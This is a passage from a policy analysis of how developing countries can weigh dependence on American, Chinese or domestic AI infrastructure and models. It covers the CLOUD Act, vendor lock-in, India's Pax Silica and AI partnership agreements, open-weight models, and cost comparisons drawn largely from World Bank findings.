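Storing data at home helps, but foreign law can still apply to it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid legal order require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored abroad. If an American cloud company controls a Kenyan hospital's records in a Nairobi data centre, those records could fall under both Kenyan and American law. The World Bank also says that the laws of a provider's home country may apply in serious criminal investigations.

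Encryption can reduce this risk. Kratsios promised "cryptographically protected confidentiality", and some chips can process data in a protected area that the cloud company cannot read. If only the hospital holds the keys, the provider can hand over little useful data. But the hospital has to set this up correctly, and it still depends on the provider to keep the service running.

Access to closed models can change quickly, as it did in June 2026 when the US government restricted Anthropic's newest ones. A hospital can usually manage with last year's model, but a bank's fraud department has a harder time because criminals keep getting newer tools.

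A hospital may find its applications harder to replace than its chips. After two years, its transcription system has a glossary of local terms, thousands of doctors' corrections and connections to the appointment and pharmacy systems. If the vendor keeps all of this, a new supplier has to rebuild it. The World Bank advises governments to avoid exclusivity clauses and to write contracts that give them ownership of this material in a form they can move.

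It also warns that dependence often begins before a contract. A cheap pilot or a donor-funded package can create so many connections that the vendor has won "in all but name" by the time the government invites bids. The Tech Prosperity Corps could have this effect, because volunteers who fit a product into a hospital's routines also make the product harder to replace.

### Owning a data centre or renting a model

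Suppose a health ministry is choosing between three ways to run its transcription system and wants to know what would happen if the US government banned all new sales and services to the country.

| Arrangement | The next morning | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a hosted American model | Transcription stops | The ministry has another supplier, if it could export its records |
| Owns a data centre but reaches a closed American model over the internet | The machines work, but transcription stops | The machines run an open-weight model instead |
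| Owns a data centre and runs an open-weight model on it | Transcription continues | The system still works, but the model is dated and failed chips are hard to replace |

Under the second arrangement, the ministry owns expensive equipment but still loses its service overnight. Kratsios's "it's yours" would be true of the building and the chips, but not of the model that writes the notes. The third arrangement offers the most protection, but it needs staff who can maintain the model, and a poor country may have few of them. For transcription alone, the ministry might need only a few servers, not the $100 million site described earlier.

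A total ban would be extreme, and the United States has good reasons to avoid one. If it cut off a friendly country's hospitals, every other buyer would notice. In August 2025 Kratsios told Scripps News that his main concern for most countries was the United States being absent and "adversaries having their chips and their AI in those countries". An administration with that worry will not lightly drive customers away. Kratsios later told Ratna that the plan was not about any one competitor, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier interview.

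A supplier can influence a customer without threatening anything. The World Bank cites the dispute over genetically modified crops, in which countries with close ties to the European Union tended to ratify an international biosafety agreement early, while those closer to the United States tended to ratify it late or not at all. A government that needs American chips might similarly hesitate to buy a Chinese network or tax an American cloud company, even if no American official has raised the subject.

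For everyday problems such as a price rise or a disappointing product, though, a ministry that rents on a short contract may have more freedom than one still paying for its own data centre.

### Building at home or buying from several suppliers

Governments can make a good case for domestic capacity even if their models would not match the best American ones. A modest national model and a publicly owned computing centre would keep essential services running in a crisis and give officials a credible alternative when they negotiate with foreign suppliers. Local engineers would learn skills they could not get by using a finished product. Malaysia spent decades assembling and testing chips for others before a local company, SkyeChip, launched the country's first advanced AI chip in 2025.

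The World Bank accepts that such measures are rational for a country trying to reduce dependence. But it warns that pursuing sovereignty can become a "development trap". A domestic data centre usually still needs foreign chips and software. If many countries build their own small stacks, each loses economies of scale, and the money comes out of budgets for health and education. A government that has promised a national data centre also cannot easily move it when residents object, as they have in Johor.

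The World Bank (2026) advises countries to adopt, adapt and then advance. A country starts with existing tools, adjusts them to its own languages, laws and conditions, and only later, if ever, tries to build frontier systems. Adapting the tools brings most of the benefit. In Nigeria, a medical AI tool recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from rich countries, where better-funded hospitals order more of them. When the bank released the advice in August, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI.

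Kratsios would agree with much of this, since he too wants countries to start with what exists and adapt it to local data and languages. But he recommends the American stack for every layer, while the World Bank wants national systems to work with several platforms and warns against "deepening dependence on any single supplier". The Bank's researchers used several suppliers themselves, sorting data for the report with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and China's DeepSeek.

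Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, call a similar approach "managed interdependence". A government lists what it depends on in each layer of the stack, decides which dependencies it can realistically reduce, and finds other suppliers for those.

Using several suppliers also has drawbacks. Their products may not work together, and if they come from different countries, the buyer may face conflicting rules. The choice of suppliers matters too. A ministry that can switch between Microsoft and Amazon is protected if one raises its prices, but not if a US export control binds both. To protect itself against US government decisions, it needs something that government cannot withdraw, such as a downloaded model or a supplier outside American jurisdiction.

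### India signs, and keeps building

India is a useful test because it has more engineers and a bigger market than most of the countries Kratsios addressed, but still imports the most advanced chips. It signed two agreements with the United States on the day of his speech.

The first was the Pax Silica declaration. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, writes that India was always likely to join, but not this quickly. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, writes that India joined as its disputes with Washington over tariffs and energy were easing.

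Pax Silica is separate from the exports programme, but Kratsios told Ratna that they were complementary because Pax Silica deals with the supply of physical inputs and the exports programme aims to get countries to use the result. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for Pax Silica, presented the group as an answer to "weaponized dependency". According to Ratna's *India, AI and America’s new 'Global South' strategy*, he said that sovereignty now comes from the ability to build. That is a more demanding standard than Kratsios's "owning and using", and a country that only bought American packages would not meet it.

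The second agreement was the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership. According to NDTV, the two governments promised regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, and support for cross-border private investment. They also intend to cooperate on access to high-end processors. NDTV gives no quantity or date for that access, whereas Qatar later obtained authorisation for up to 300,000 chips.

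India's foreign ministry called the agreements a milestone and mentioned "trusted compute" among the benefits, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). In July Vinay Kwatra, India's ambassador in Washington, said the opportunity for the two countries "extends from chips to neural networks", according to USISPF (2026), a US-India business group. He also stressed India's own national programmes for semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The ministry and Kwatra were praising a partnership, which doesn't amount to endorsing Kratsios's case for buying the full stack.

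India's position varies by layer:

- In hardware it remains dependent. The government aims to have 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI, in its national computing programme by the end of 2026, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. American companies design most such chips.
- In cloud services it is inviting foreigners in. The World Bank reports a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators.
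- In models it has companies of its own, including Sarvam AI, which built models from scratch to work better in Indian languages.
- In applications it has a strong public foundation. The government's Unified Payments Interface, which any private company can build on, carried about 70 percent of the country's digital payments in the fiscal year 2023–24.

India's payments system is probably its best example of practical sovereignty. The state controls the rules for connecting to it, so a bank or shop can change its software without leaving the network. India could do something similar for medical records, letting hospitals choose among American, Indian and open-weight transcription tools that all use the same public format.

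Singh and colleagues include an essay arguing that India should seek "strategic leverage" in hardware instead of attempting a "sovereignty moonshot". India would become good at a step that other countries need, such as packaging and testing processors, and use that position in negotiations. It would still depend on American chips, but the dependence would be more mutual.

India is also diversifying its partnerships through an agreement with Japan to strengthen both countries' AI industries, set out in PMIndia's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. But it is still closely tied to the United States, and Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, expects the February agreements to bring the two countries' chip supply chains and computing closer together.

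### What China offers

A buyer can use Chinese AI without signing anything with China. Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, which trail the leading closed American ones by some months. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are free to download. A hospital can run a suitable one on its own machines or a rented server without sending patient data to China.

China also offers infrastructure through its Digital Silk Road, which began in 2015 as part of the Belt and Road Initiative and covers 5G networks, undersea cables, data centres and AI laboratories, according to the World Bank. China's main supplier of AI hardware is Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators compete with Nvidia's. Huawei makes far fewer accelerators than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work. Buyers also face some legal risk, because BIS warned companies in May 2025 about dealing in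 China's advanced chips.

A country that installs Huawei equipment depends on China for replacements much as a country with Nvidia equipment depends on the United States. China has used this kind of power too, by restricting exports of rare earths and the technology for processing them, and by extending its controls to foreign products made with Chinese inputs. But it suspended several of the latest measures until November 2026.

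| Offer | Attraction for a buyer with little money | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted American service | No equipment to buy, and access to the strongest models | The supplier or Washington can end access |
| American package with a data centre | Possible US loans, insurance and technical help | Debt, and dependence on the United States for new chips |
| Chinese open-weight model | No charge for the model, which also runs offline | The buyer has to find machines and skilled staff |
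| Data centre with Huawei hardware | An alternative to American chips, possibly with Chinese finance | Less efficient chips, legal risk and dependence on China |

The price of using a model is often the smallest problem. The World Bank reports that processing a million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) with a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. For a group of clinics producing 1,000 patient notes a day at 2,000 tokens each, the yearly bill would have fallen from $14,600 to about $51. Newer models and speech recognition cost more, but for many clinics the electricity, internet connection and training would still be the larger expense.

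Low prices weaken one argument for Chinese models, because a clinic may save little by avoiding an American service. But they don't affect the argument about control, because a downloaded model keeps working even if a company or government changes its policy. American open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma, offer the same protection, and Kratsios mentioned American open-source models in his speech. A country that chooses one can accept much of his offer and still keep a copy that nobody can withdraw.

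Countries that rely on open models for sovereignty may have fewer options in the future. Open models made up 56 percent of notable new releases in 2020 but about 40 percent in 2025, and Meta, once the leading American publisher of open-weight models, released Muse Spark as a closed model. If American companies keep their best models closed and Chinese companies do not, governments that care most about control will have more reason to choose Chinese models.

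Kratsios contrasted American models with ones that have "embedded political orthodoxies", and some Chinese models do avoid subjects that Beijing censors. That is a serious fault in a history tutor but matters little in a tool that turns a consultation into notes.

### Other governments hedge in different ways

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have come closest to following Kratsios's advice. Both import American infrastructure on a large scale while building up national companies, HUMAIN and G42. Consensus Drift describes them as live experiments in doing both, but doubts that poorer countries can afford to build national companies too. Poorer countries that plan to adopt now and build later may never get to build.

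Japan wants to be a seller too. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs resembles the Indian agreement but adds that the signatories will explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. A country whose companies supply parts of a package has some influence over it. The statement also supports both open and closed models.

Singapore has signed the Pax Silica declaration, but its national AI programme also publishes SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. Chile's national AI centre has a similar project for Latin America, Latam-GPT. Both projects follow the World Bank's second step, since their developers can build on existing open models instead of paying to train a frontier one.

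By August 2026, 14 countries besides the United States had signed the Pax Silica declaration, among them Australia, South Korea, Sweden and the Philippines. Few are developing countries. The World Bank found that signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade, while the United States relies less on them as markets. Washington is trying to widen the group's work. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department plans to spend up to $50 million on a system to verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs. Panama will test it first.

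Consensus Drift reports that several people in New Delhi wondered whether the United States was still a predictable partner, a doubt that had little to do with AI. Loans, teams of volunteers and ownership of the data centre do not address that worry. Contract terms that guarantee continued maintenance, notice before a cut-off and the right to take data elsewhere would partly address it. These terms would also have to cover ordinary commercial sales, because most American AI reaches foreign customers outside the exports programme.
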